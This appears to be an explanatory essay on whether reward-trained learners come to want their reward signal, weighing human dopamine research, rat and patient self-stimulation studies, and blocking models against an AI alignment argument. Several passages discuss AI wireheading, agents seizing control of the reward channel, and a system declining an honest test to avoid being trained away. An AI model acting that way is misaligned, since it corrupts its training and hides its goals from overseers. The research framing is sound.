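# Humans and dopamine as evidence on whether a learner comes to pursue its own reward signal

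## The argument, and what "the signal" means in a brain

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries something, receives a reward signal that rates the result (a number or, in an animal, a pattern of nerve activity), and changes so that well-rated behaviour becomes more likely. Psychologists studied this kind of learning in animals, computer scientists turned it into algorithms, and AI companies now use those algorithms to train language models. In people and other mammals, midbrain neurons that release the chemical dopamine help carry out this kind of learning.

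Some AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, argue that a capable learner trained by reward will come to want the reward signal itself. Humans are the standard counter-example. Dopamine helps to teach people what to do, yet most of them pursue food, status and friendship without thinking about dopamine. Whether this refutes the argument depends on what the researchers claim and on what counts as "the signal" in a brain.

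### Learning to like a rice pudding

A woman buys rice pudding for the first time from a café near her office. She is hungry and doesn't expect much. The pudding is sweet and smells of cinnamon, and circuits in her brain respond to the taste and the nourishment. Their output is a reward signal, which is a quantity inside a brain or a training process that measures how good the last step was and that the learner uses to compute how to change. This change, called reinforcement, makes whatever she just did or thought more likely in similar situations, so the next time she passes the café at lunchtime she is a little more likely to go in.

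She also leaves with an estimate. Value is the learner's own estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, plan or thing, and the café now has some. Her second pudding produces a prediction error, which is the reward she receives minus the reward she expected. With r for the reward, V for the value and α for a learning rate between 0 and 1, the simplest version of the rule is:

δ = r − V

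new V = V + αδ

Suppose the pudding is worth 10, the café's value starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The first visit gives an error of 10 and raises the value to 5. The second gives an error of 5 and raises it to 7.5, and the third gives an error of 2.5 and raises it to 8.75. The pudding is still worth 10, but each visit teaches less because the café's value is already closer to 10. If the fourth pudding is burnt and worth only 4, the error is −4.75 and the value drops to about 6.4. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes the same rule in the brain, in which a better outcome than expected raises the value of the cue that came before it and a worse one lowers it.

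The formula leaves open what the value attaches to. Just before the first spoonful she had seen the café's sign, smelled cinnamon, remembered a colleague's recommendation and half-heard a song on the radio. Credit assignment is the process that determines which of these cues, thoughts or actions a prediction error strengthens or weakens. The pudding and the colleague's company are world targets, things outside the learning machinery that usually come before reward. If credit goes mostly to world targets, she will want puddings and company, but if it goes to a thought such as "this will set off my reward circuits", she may come to want the activation of those circuits.

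### The argument in four steps

1. Anything in the world that a learner might pursue sometimes comes apart from reinforcement.
2. The signal nearest the update never comes apart from it, because the learner computes the update from that signal.
3. Training favours goals that fit reinforcement better.
4. So a capable learner ends up with the signal as its goal.

The following table illustrates steps 1 and 2 with an invented example. The woman eats five versions of the pudding, each for the first time and with no expectations, so the reward equals the prediction error. She is hungry in every row except the third. "Flavour" means aroma, which she can't detect when her nose is blocked.

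| Meal | Calories | Sweetness | Flavour | Reward signal | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pudding | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Artificially sweetened, few calories | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ordinary pudding, eaten when full | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ordinary pudding, blocked nose | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Bland but nourishing | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

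Calories don't match reinforcement in two rows. The artificially sweetened pudding is reinforcing though it has hardly any calories, and the pudding eaten on a full stomach has plenty but isn't reinforcing. Sweetness also fails to match in two rows, and flavour in three. Only the reward signal matches reinforcement in every row.

A critic could combine simple targets into a rival that also matches all five rows, such as "food that is sweet or nourishing, eaten while hungry." More rows would probably rule out that rival, but the critic would then revise it to fit them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motivations training strengthens, uses the term "kludge" for a set of narrow motivations, some active only in certain contexts, that together earn as much reward as seeking reward would. Step 1 is therefore much easier to defend for single, simple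 targets than for every combination of them.

Evidence from monkeys supports the separation of object from signal. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task* (Hill, Hickman and colleagues, 2024), male rhesus monkeys with several years of practice bid for juice under auction rules that made honest bids the most profitable. Their bids for physically identical amounts of juice still varied from trial to trial, and the responses of their dopamine neurons varied with the bids. This resembles the full-stomach row, where the signal also changes while the juice stays the same, except that here the signal varied by degrees and did not fall to zero.

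A version of step 2 appears in work on artificial agents. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, considers an AI whose job is to put an apricot on a plate. Its training responds to a percept of success, which a sufficiently advanced agent could produce in other ways, for instance by taking control of the channel that delivers the reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that must infer its goal from its observations. Its designers send a large reward to indicate that something about the world pleases them. The agent may conclude that the goal was the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that", since the reward was sent on every occasion the agent can learn from. An agent that acts on this conclusion is wireheading, which means acting directly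 on the reward signal or its measurement instead of bringing about what the signal normally responds to. The result concerns what an ideal reasoner cannot rule out, and does not establish how likely an actual trained system is to draw the conclusion.

It is also less obvious than it sounds which quantity is nearest the update. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "reward" loosely, for whatever feedback signal the training process uses to calculate its changes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* is fussier. In the basic form of a common algorithm, policy gradient, training reinforces each action in proportion to its return, the sum of the rewards from that moment on:

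Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + ...

Here γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Rewards affect how strongly training reinforces an action only through the return. The distinction between reward and return often has no practical effect, because developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of a task, and the two then coincide. But a learner with "the signal" as its goal could have any of several goals, which favor different actions when the quantities differ.

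### How much step 3 can carry

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) states step 3 as a heuristic that, all else equal, a trained system is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. One of its examples is maximising the number that a human supervisor records. The essay on behavioural selection reaches a similar conclusion by considering what causes a motivation to gain influence. It defines a reward-seeker as an agent that chooses actions because it expects them to score well in training. In the essay's simplest model, a motivation gains influence only by scoring well, so no other motivation can do better than reward-seeking.

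Varied training may strengthen the case, because a habit of asking what will score well can be reinforced by every task, while a habit of picking up litter is reinforced only by litter tasks. *Physics of RL* formalises this intuition in toy models. The advantage depends on whether what the learner learns in one environment carries over to the next.

The behavioural selection essay treats fit as crucial but not overriding, because a learner starts with dispositions of its own and training stops well short of the optimum. Many current language models probably finish training without trying certain cheats that would have been rewarded, and training cannot reinforce what a model never tries. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the essay's model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might turn out to be the main influence on what an AI wants.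 That is a large omission in a comparison with people, who sometimes change what they want after thinking about it.

There is a further gap between steps 3 and 4. A learner cannot want its reward signal until it has some idea of it, and that idea has to be active when credit is assigned. In a comment under *Reward is not enough*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes guesses that the brain mainly raises the value of whatever became active in a person's model of the world about half a second before the prediction error, though he is unsure of the details. If the reward signal is part of that model, it may gain value, and the person would then want to wirehead. Byrnes thinks this can happen but is "not inevitable".

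The human counter-example is an objection to step 3. In people's lives, food, status and friendship do not always coincide with reinforcement, as step 1 requires, and dopamine signals follow reinforcement more closely, roughly as step 2 requires. If a closer fit to reinforcement were enough to make a learner pursue something, most adults would by now pursue those signals. They appear not to, so either training does not favour the best-fitting goal or something else regularly outweighs that goal's advantage. This is compatible with the heuristic, which holds only "all else equal", but not with the confident conclusion in step 4, at least for learners like us.

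The counter-example is also evidence only against a strong reward drive, which is wanting the reward signal and nothing else. People's devotion to their friends is no evidence against a weak reward drive, which is wanting more of the signal, other things equal.

### Three things that people call "the signal"

The brain's innate reward signal comes from circuits that evolved to respond to things such as sugar, warmth and company. It is the closest match to the reward that a programmer specifies. But people can barely observe this signal, which weakens the counter-example. Nobody in the Middle Ages could have wanted more activity in their reward circuits, because nobody knew they had any, so medieval people's attachment to their friends is poor evidence about a learner that understands its own training. Someone who has read some neuroscience and still prefers dinner with friends is better evidence,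 although reading about a circuit doesn't give them the ability to operate it.

Of the three quantities, the dopamine prediction error is the closest to the update. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* describes such errors as teaching signals. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, a reward that is better than predicted activates dopamine neurons, one that is worse depresses them, and a fully predicted reward draws no response. The size of the response also depends on what the reward is worth to the animal at the time. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* reports that surprises of equal physical size produce larger responses in the range where the animal's utility rises most steeply. The signal matches learning well but not perfectly. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) calls it essential for changes in the connections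 between neurons and for "a range of" learning situations, rather than for all of them.

If the signal is prediction error, hardly anyone pursues it. This looks like a very strong counter-example, but it is weak evidence about a learner whose signal can simply stay high, because prediction errors are hard to sustain. The woman's tenth pudding is delicious but produces almost no prediction error. To keep the errors coming, she would need puddings that kept getting better than she expected, and each success would raise her expectations. A drug or an electrode that drives the neurons directly could get around this, but under ordinary conditions, pursuing prediction errors makes them harder to get.

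Most people take "reward" to mean felt pleasure. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) separates the effects of reward on learning, approach, choice and emotion. It ties learning to prediction errors, and notes that emotions are difficult to investigate in animals. So it is not obvious that the brain computes its updates from pleasure, and step 2 may fail for this meaning of "reward". But people know pleasure at first hand and plainly seek it some of the time, and a hedonist would say they never seek anything else. The counter-example's factual premise is therefore in dispute for this meaning, and even proof that people seek only pleasure would not show that they pursue their training signal.

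"Reward" can also be defined in a way that makes the question trivial. Slides from 2026 by de Font Reaulx contrast reward as an innate signal with reward as the satisfaction of goals that a person has acquired. On the second view, someone who wants friendship for its own sake and gets it has received reward, so "people pursue reward" is true almost by definition and provides no evidence about wireheading. The first view makes love and science mere means to a signal and implies that the best life consists of pressing a button, but people tend to treat such behaviour as pathological and can resist it on reflection.

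### Signal without object, object without signal

Offering an agent a choice between the signal without the object and the object without the signal is a better way to tell which it pursues than any definition of reward. Writers on artificial agents use the same choice to identify agents that optimise reward.

The answer can differ between targets for the same person. If the woman had to choose between enjoying rice pudding without eating any and eating it without enjoyment, she may well choose the enjoyment, especially if she has already eaten lunch. She may hesitate much longer between a perfect feeling of friendship with no friend and a friend who really is fond of her but whose company doesn't activate her reward circuits. Choosing the signal in the pudding case shows at most a weak reward drive.

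A man who chooses diet cola gives up calories but keeps sweetness. His choice shows that calories were not his target, but it doesn't show whether the signal is, because sweetness is also a property of the drink. An offer is also a good test only if the agent believes it. Redwood Research discusses a version for AI systems called an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer a system full control of its training inside an isolated container and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that wants reward might still decline because it suspects that the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away.

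Timing also matters because receiving the signal changes the agent. Each delivery can reinforce the choice that led to it. A person may refuse the signal before ever having had it and accept it after a hundred doses without being inconsistent, because the doses have changed them.

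## From 1954: electrodes in the reward pathway of rats and patients

Since the 1950s, researchers have implanted electrodes in rats, and doctors in patients, at points where electric current acts as a reward. Some of these rats and patients spent hours on self-stimulation, which means working to deliver current, light or a drug to one's own reward pathway. The pathway runs from the midbrain, where the dopamine neurons are, through the hypothalamus at the base of the brain to regions near the front. Electrical stimulation is imprecise because it excites every kind of cell near the electrode's tip, but it comes close to giving a brain its reward signal without the food or company that normally triggers it.

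### The rat that kept coming back

The discovery was partly an accident. James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, had planned to study a midbrain system that controls sleep. In a recollection reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds says a group at Yale had just found a place in the brain where current made animals avoid whatever had provoked it. He wanted to learn whether animals would seek out current in other places. One of the first rats had an electrode in a part of the brain connected with smell. It roamed an enclosure about five feet square, and the experimenter pressed a button to stimulate it whenever it approached one corner. He more or less expected the rat to learn to stay away, but it kept returning. According to SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, a historical page from a society for research on eating and drinking, Milner then built a Skinner box, a cage with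 a lever that measures how much an animal will work for something.

In the experiment that Olds and Milner published in 1954, pressing a lever delivered only a brief pulse of current to the brain. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, in the middle of the forebrain, pressed it continually, at a rate comparable to that of rats working for natural rewards. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the two researchers inferred from this rate that the current was rewarding in itself.

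Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reviewed the experiments that followed and gave fuller measurements. The rat stepped on a pedal to receive a shock of at most half a second, and had to release the pedal and press again to get another. As a control, some rats had a pedal with no current. They pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because they had to step on it to look out of the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. Rats pressed 200 or more times even in the first hour when the current was rewarding, and only two or three times in the whole procedure when it was punishing.

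At the best sites a rat began searching after its very first shock. It sniffed in the corners and handled whatever was in its path until it happened on the pedal again, and after two or three presses it settled down to one or two a second. The rates varied greatly with the position of the electrode:

| Site of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Midbrain, near the interpeduncular nucleus | up to 7,000 |
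| Posterior hypothalamus | often about 5,000 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | about 3,000 |
| Anterior forebrain | about 200 |
| No current, after the first hour | about 5 or fewer |

Rewarding sites were also common. In an early attempt at a random sample, Olds placed 76 electrodes in the midbrain and forebrain. Rats worked for current at 36 of these points and avoided it at 11. Current at the other 29 had no effect on motivation.

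Rats might press a pedal often because a small, confined box produces a kind of compulsion, and not because they want the current. Olds tested this by moving the pedal to the end of a maze. He kept two groups of rats without food for 24 hours, then had one run for current and the other for food. The rats running for current learned almost as fast as the others and were equally fast by the end. They took over 100 seconds on average on the first run of the first day, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the first runs of the next three days. Before each of these later runs they had received no current since the previous day, so they didn't need recent stimulation to start running.

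Olds also made rats cross a grid that shocked their feet before they could reach the next three doses. Well-fed rats tolerated far more painful shocks for current than rats that had gone a day without food did for a meal. He estimated that the drive was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a 24-hour hunger. A day without food is far from starvation, so this result shows only that the drive for current was stronger than a moderate need.

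A rat could do all this without having any idea of its reward signal. The current arrives almost as soon as the rat steps on the pedal, and credit assignment then raises the value of the pedal and of the path to it, much as the first rice pudding raised the value of the café. To the rat, the pedal may just be an extraordinarily good thing in the world. So the experiments are good evidence that a learner which has stumbled on a direct route to its own reward pathway may come to prefer that route to food, but poor evidence that a learner would look for such a route because it understood how its own learning works.

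The current also probably does not act as one general-purpose reward. Olds tested many rats hungry one day and full the next, and many pressed faster when hungry, though only within a limited range of currents. At 10 microamperes, one rat averaged 200 percent more presses when hungry, but hunger made no difference at any other level. Testosterone had an even sharper effect on a castrated rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the forebrain. The rat pressed for 15 microamperes when injections kept its testosterone high, but would not press even for 55 when the level was low. The sites where hunger increased pressing tended to be sites where testosterone reduced it, and vice versa. Olds concluded that there were separate reward systems for food, sex and other drives. If so, a rat that presses for current may be more like a person who eats artificially sweetened pudding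 than an agent that maximises a number.

### Do rats press until they starve?

The popular story that rats with such electrodes will ignore food and press until they die has a real experiment behind it, but the result depended on what the rats could choose between and how much time they had to choose. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, a study of long-term stimulation in rats, describes the story as the prevailing idea of the last four decades.

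In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy reported an experiment in which rats had one short session a day with two levers, one for food and one for electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats got no food outside the session. Those with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the session pressing for stimulation that they went without food to the point of starvation.

The test was severe because a rat could not use both levers at once, and it could not make up for a missed meal in the evening. The current also came immediately, whereas most of the harm from not eating came after the session. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that food deprivation often greatly increased self-stimulation at sites in the lateral hypothalamus, the part of the hypothalamus most closely tied to eating. If the same was true of the starving rats, each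 missed meal increased their drive to press the lever that had caused them to miss it.

In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) let one rat stimulate its brain day and night for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute over the entire period, or about 42,000 a day and 840,000 in all. The experimenters ended the session, and found no evidence in the daily records that the rat would have stopped on its own.

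This counts against the starvation story, though it sounds like a more extreme version of it. A rat without water dies within days, and one without food can't keep up work like this for almost three weeks, so the animal must have had both within reach and used them. Its average rate left time for that. At the one or two presses a second that Olds saw at his best sites, 29.2 presses a minute would take 15 to 30 seconds of each minute. If the rat pressed at a similar pace, it may have spent a quarter to half of its time pressing, leaving the rest for eating and sleeping. We can't tell from the rate whether it ate enough to keep its weight steady. One rat can show that starvation isn't inevitable, but not how often it happens.

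Olds had seen a milder version of this pattern in continuous runs of up to 48 hours. A rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook caption, mentions both 24 hours without rest and rates of up to 5,000 an hour, but the long run that Olds presented as typical in 1958 was slower. Other rats had much less endurance. One with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had an hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the whole day. It seems to have become sated, as an animal does with food. So even among the sites that a rat will work to stimulate, only some produce a demand without an obvious limit.

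The researchers who studied long-term stimulation claim to refute the old idea "unambiguously". They delivered current continuously for up to six weeks to the medial forebrain bundle, a main nerve tract in the reward pathway. The rats lost weight at first, stabilised within one to three weeks and then gained weight while the current was still on. This is good evidence that the stimulation alone doesn't ruin a rat's appetite or health. But these rats received the current whatever they did. They never had to give up a meal for it, so the result doesn't show what they would have chosen.

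The same current can make a rat eat more. In the 1962 study, every rat that ate when stimulated in the lateral hypothalamus also self-stimulated at high rates, and the experimenters could not produce the eating without the reward. Olds also describes a forebrain site where stimulation raised food intake by almost 50 percent and where the rat pressed the pedal over 1,000 times an hour. So the rats that starved still had a strong appetite for food, but their schedule made them choose between food and the pedal, and their appetite for the pedal was even stronger.

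### Heath's patients

A rat can't report what the current feels like, which is one reason people are still interested in the patients of Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans. In the 1950s, Heath began implanting electrodes in institutionalized patients with epilepsy, schizophrenia, depression and other severe conditions. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, he hoped to find the source of these disorders in the brain and perhaps to cure some of them by stimulation.

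The most famous of these patients is a young man known as B-19, whom Charles Moan and Heath described in 1972. He was depressed and suicidal and had used many drugs. Surgeons placed electrodes at nine sites in his brain, and after he had healed for three months, staff stimulated each site in turn. According to HuffPost, only the septal electrode produced pleasurable sensations.

After that, Heath let B-19 have a push-button device for limited periods. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes counts of 1,200 stimulations of his septal region in one three-hour period, and 1,500 and 900 on two other occasions. The first count averages 400 an hour, or one press every nine seconds, which is less than a tenth of the rate that Olds often recorded from the posterior hypothalamus of rats. Heath wrote that the patient reported "feelings of pleasure,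 alertness and warmth (good will)", as well as sexual arousal, and that he protested each time the staff took the device away. Moan and Heath also described "an almost overwhelming euphoria and elation". The sessions were short and took place in a hospital, so they can't show what B-19 would have neglected if he had been free to take the device home.

*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, which Heath published in 1963, describes two other patients and concludes that people will stimulate some regions at a high frequency for reasons other than pleasure. One of them, a man with epilepsy, pressed most often to stimulate a site in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, even though it frustrated him. He said the current almost brought back a memory, and he kept pressing in the hope of recalling it. With only the counts of his presses, the staff would have concluded that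 this was his favourite site.

The other patient had narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleep. He carried a small stimulator with a built-in counter for 17 weeks. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, an extract from a book by the physiologist José Delgado, reports that his highest count came from a point in the septal region. The man said this button felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never got there and often became impatient and anxious. It also relieved his narcolepsy. Someone who presses a button to stay awake is, at least some of the time, using his reward pathway for an ordinary goal outside it. We can't tell from the man's total how many presses were for staying awake and how many were for the feeling.

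Heath's work with B-19 was unethical in ways that also weaken the evidence. The young man was in police custody for marijuana possession when he agreed to take part, so it is hard to regard his consent as free. One aim was to change his sexual orientation, and to that end Heath arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute in the laboratory. A patient in that position depends on his doctor and has reason to report what the doctor hopes to hear. Heath also advocated the treatment, ran the sessions and co-wrote the account. The press counts would be stronger evidence alongside counts from a disconnected button, like the control hours Olds recorded with his rats. They still make it likely that B-19 was keen to press, but we can learn little from them about why, and less about how a person with a better life outside the laboratory would behave.

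### A woman at home with the controls

Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a less contrived case in 1986. A middle-aged woman had an electrode implanted in her thalamus to treat chronic pain, with a device that let her control the current. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, and she began to use it compulsively. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to get a higher current.

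The woman lived at home and no one had recruited her for an experiment on reward, so her case avoids several of the problems with B-19. It is also the only one of these human cases that resembles the starvation story. She had other things she could do and people who wanted her attention, and she gave up much of both.

But her descriptions of the experience are far from blissful. Portenoy's team reported that the erotic sensations often came with "an undercurrent of anxiety". During a session in the clinic she became extremely thirsty, drank a lot and felt alternately hot and cold. She was strongly aroused but had no orgasm. She also had the electrode to relieve chronic pain, which gave her a reason other than enjoyment to turn up the current.

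### Pressing without pleasure

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach reviewed these cases and doubt that most of the "pleasure electrodes" caused much pleasure. They point out that the published accounts never quote B-19 saying that the current felt good, or describe him exclaiming over it. The claims of pleasure come mostly from the experimenters. The stimulation made B-19 want to press the button again, and it increased his desire for sex rather than replacing it. Berridge and Kringelbach think the electrodes mainly produced wanting, the pull towards a thing, and little liking, the pleasure of having it.

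This explains the mixture of eagerness and discomfort in Portenoy's patient better than the idea of a pleasure button does, and it also fits the narcoleptic man's impatience. Results from rats support this explanation too. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that stimulating the lateral hypothalamus made rats eat at least four times more than normal. The rats' facial reactions to sugar, which resemble those of human infants, showed no increase in enjoyment and, if anything, a little more disgust.

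The re-reading is less secure for B-19. Moan and Heath wrote that his euphoria was evident "both behaviorally and introspectively", which implies that he told them about it. A reader may fairly distrust their summary, but the lack of a quotation from B-19 is weak evidence that he felt nothing pleasant. Berridge and Kringelbach themselves accept that some electrodes may cause real pleasure and that others plainly relieve pain or distress. A person might press eagerly for either. Olds had popularised the phrase "pleasure centers" in 1956, but in his last publication he wrote that the question of a common factor such as pleasure was still unanswered.

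Whether the current produced pleasure or mostly wanting affects whether these patients can be said to have pursued their reward signal. If the current was blissful, a patient had an obvious reason to choose it, and someone who had only heard about the bliss might choose it too. If it mostly produced wanting, there may have been very little to look forward to, and a description of the experience would give an outsider no particular reason to try it. The urge to press would then be an effect of earlier stimulation, so heavy self-stimulation would look less like a considered preference for reward over everything else.

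### Patients who ask for more

Doctors now use deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's disease, obsessive-compulsive disorder, chronic pain and, more experimentally, depression. A pulse generator under the skin sends current through permanent electrodes, and the medical team chooses the settings. Some targets are in the reward pathway, including the nucleus accumbens, a region near the front of the brain that receives a lot of dopamine.

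If current in that region were irresistible, one would expect these patients to beg for more, and at least one did ask for more. In 2012, Matthis Synofzik and colleagues described a German man with obsessive-compulsive and anxiety disorders who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. He became happier as doctors raised the voltage in steps, and at the highest setting he felt an almost overwhelming happiness that he described as a bit too much. They settled on a lower setting. The next day he asked whether they could turn it up slightly so that he might feel happier in the following weeks, and the neurologist refused. He wanted more stimulation than he was getting but less than the maximum, which suggests a weak reward drive at most.

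Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues stimulated the nucleus accumbens in people with severe depression, and in 2008 they reported no effects on liking during stimulation. Patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on, so they had no reason to ask for it. One man noticed no change, but remarked that he was in Cologne and had never visited its cathedral. He went to see it the day after his operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, which had been a favourite pastime twelve years earlier. If the current caused these wishes, it made the patients want to do other things, and they showed no sign of wanting the current itself.

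How doctors deliver the current may explain part of the difference. In Olds's box the current followed a press and stopped within half a second, so the press was the obvious action to reinforce. A pulse generator that runs all day rewards no particular action. The patient has no button to press, and the current may make whatever is on the patient's mind more attractive. The electrode positions and the patients' illnesses also differ, so delivery can't be the whole explanation.

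Stimulation can also go wrong when the patient doesn't ask for more of it. In 2003 Jan Herzog and colleagues described a woman with an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's disease. She behaved as if she were in love with two neurologists, went on clothes-buying binges, and later became hostile and convinced that her sons were conspiring against her. Here too, the current intensified her interest in people and things.

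It is hard to say how common these responses are, because requests for a higher setting and refusals both appear in the literature as single case reports. Doctors write up striking patients, and few would publish a paper about someone who was satisfied with the voltage. To estimate the rate of requests, researchers would need to count everyone with an electrode in a given region who had the chance to ask. Clinics would presumably have noticed by now if most of these patients craved more current, but that inference rests on a lack of reports and applies only to the settings doctors use.

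### Where self-stimulation took over

The heavy users had all received the current before they chose it. Olds's rats first stepped on the pedal because they were looking out of the box. Staff had tried out B-19's electrodes one by one before they handed him the button, and Portenoy's patient had her implant for pain. None of them worked out in advance that an electrode would be rewarding and then set out to get one.

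The current also arrived immediately and took almost no effort to get. Rats would run a maze or cross a painful grid for it, so they could tolerate some effort and delay, but only on the scale of seconds or minutes. The rewards of a friendship come over months, and the credit for them is spread over many actions, whereas one small movement on a pedal gets nearly all the credit for the current, thousands of times a day.

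A meal becomes less rewarding as the stomach fills, which is why the pudding eaten on a full stomach produced no reinforcement. Current in the hypothalamus bypasses this natural limit, and Olds's rats kept pressing at the same rate in daily one-hour tests for months. But rats with forebrain electrodes slowed down when they had all day, so direct access to a rewarding site isn't enough by itself to produce endless pressing.

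The alternatives to stimulation were usually poor as well. Olds's box contained little except the pedal, Routtenberg and Lindy's rats had to give up their only meal of the day to get current, and B-19 was a patient in custody. When Valenstein and Beer gave a rat unlimited time, it pressed an enormous number of times and still survived. No single experiment varied all these circumstances one by one, so it is unclear how much each contributes, or whether a sufficiently well-placed electrode could produce the same behavior without some of them.

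Portenoy's patient is the hardest to explain by a lack of alternatives, because she had a home and a family. But even she doesn't fit the description of a strong reward drive, because she at times begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator. Each time, she demanded it back after a short break.

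## 1968 to 2025: prediction errors, and why an early cue can keep the credit

Portenoy's patient had a dial that controlled the current in her own brain, but most people never have anything like it. They learn to value food and company in infancy and hear of dopamine years later, if at all. The order may matter, because a cue that already predicts a reward can keep a later cue from gaining much value. Psychologists call this blocking, and Byrnes has used it to explain how a learner might avoid coming to pursue its own reward signal. But blocking protects the older cue less reliably than the standard example suggests.

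### Kamin's noise and light

In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats to press a lever for food, then played them a noise that ended in an electric shock. The rats learned to stop pressing when the noise came on, so the drop in pressing showed how strongly they expected the shock. Kamin then switched on a light together with the noise, again followed by a shock. When he later showed them the light alone, they went on pressing almost as usual. Other rats got just as many shocks after the light and noise together but had never heard the noise alone, and they nearly stopped pressing when they saw the light.

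The light had come before the shock equally often in both groups, so an animal needs more than closeness in time to learn. Kamin proposed that the outcome must also surprise the animal, an idea that *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* traces into later formal models. The same thing happens with food. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a rat that has learned that a light predicts food and then gets a sound along with the light. The rat still responds to the light but behaves as if the sound predicted nothing.

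Animals in these experiments seem able to perceive the new cue, since they learn about it if the experimenter changes the size or sensory properties of the reward (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*). Blocking also varies in strength. The insect paper mentions researchers who had trouble replicating it in rats, and *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents* covers a range of human responses to a blocked cue.

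### One error for all the cues

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned Kamin's idea into a formula in 1972. It differs from the rule for the rice pudding in one respect, which *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* calls slight but critical. The learner computes a single prediction error from the combined value of all the cues present, and every one of those cues changes by that error times a learning rate:

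change in V for each cue present = α × (r − sum of V over all cues present)

Suppose the reward is worth 1 and the learning rate α is 0.2. Cue A appears alone before the reward, and its value rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488. After 20 trials it is about 0.99. Cue B then appears together with A for another 20 trials. The first error is about 0.012, so B gains 0.002. A gains the same amount, which makes the next error smaller, and B finishes at about 0.006. If the two cues had started together from zero, each would have reached 0.5.

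Because cues presented together share a single error, a cue can also lose value even though the same reward follows it every time. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment in which Rescorla first rewarded two cues separately and then presented them together with the usual reward. The animals afterwards responded less to each cue. Under the formula, two cues worth 1 each predict a reward of 2, so a reward of 1 is less than predicted and both values fall towards 0.5.

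### What happens when the first cue is imperfect

Unlike cue A in the first example, food and friendship are imperfect predictors of reward. In the argument for a reward drive, the learner meets an imperfect cue early and a perfect one later.

Suppose cue A starts with a value of 1 and appears on every trial, but the reward comes on only 90 percent of trials. Cue B appears on every rewarded trial and no others. While the rewards keep coming, almost nothing changes, because A already predicts them. When A appears without a reward, the error is −1 and A drops to 0.8. B's value doesn't change because B was absent. On the next rewarded trial, the two cues together predict only 0.8. Over the next few rewarded trials they split the missing 0.2 equally, which leaves A at 0.9 and B at 0.1. Each unrewarded trial therefore leads to about a tenth of A's current value moving to B.

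| Failures of A so far | Trials, if A fails on 10% | Trials, if A fails on 1% | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 70 | 700 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

On average the values settle at A = 0 and B = 1, where neither kind of trial produces an error. A falls to about 37 percent of its starting value (one time constant) in about 100 trials if it fails on 10 percent of them, and in about 1,000 if it fails on 1 percent.

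Learning about a faint cue is slower. *How common is a common error term* gives the full formula, with one learning rate for the cue and another for the outcome. If B's overall rate is 0.02 while A's stays at 0.2, the time constants grow to about 600 and 5,500 trials.

So a good first predictor delays learning about the best predictor but does not prevent it. The delay may not be long. Someone who eats three meals a day eats about 1,100 a year, so a food cue that failed at one meal in a hundred would lose most of its value within a year to an equally noticeable cue that never failed. Learning rates probably fall with experience, which would lengthen the delay, and nobody knows the right rate for a person's attachment to food. But if blocking were the only thing that kept adults from wanting their reward signal, we should expect it to fail for many of them by middle age.

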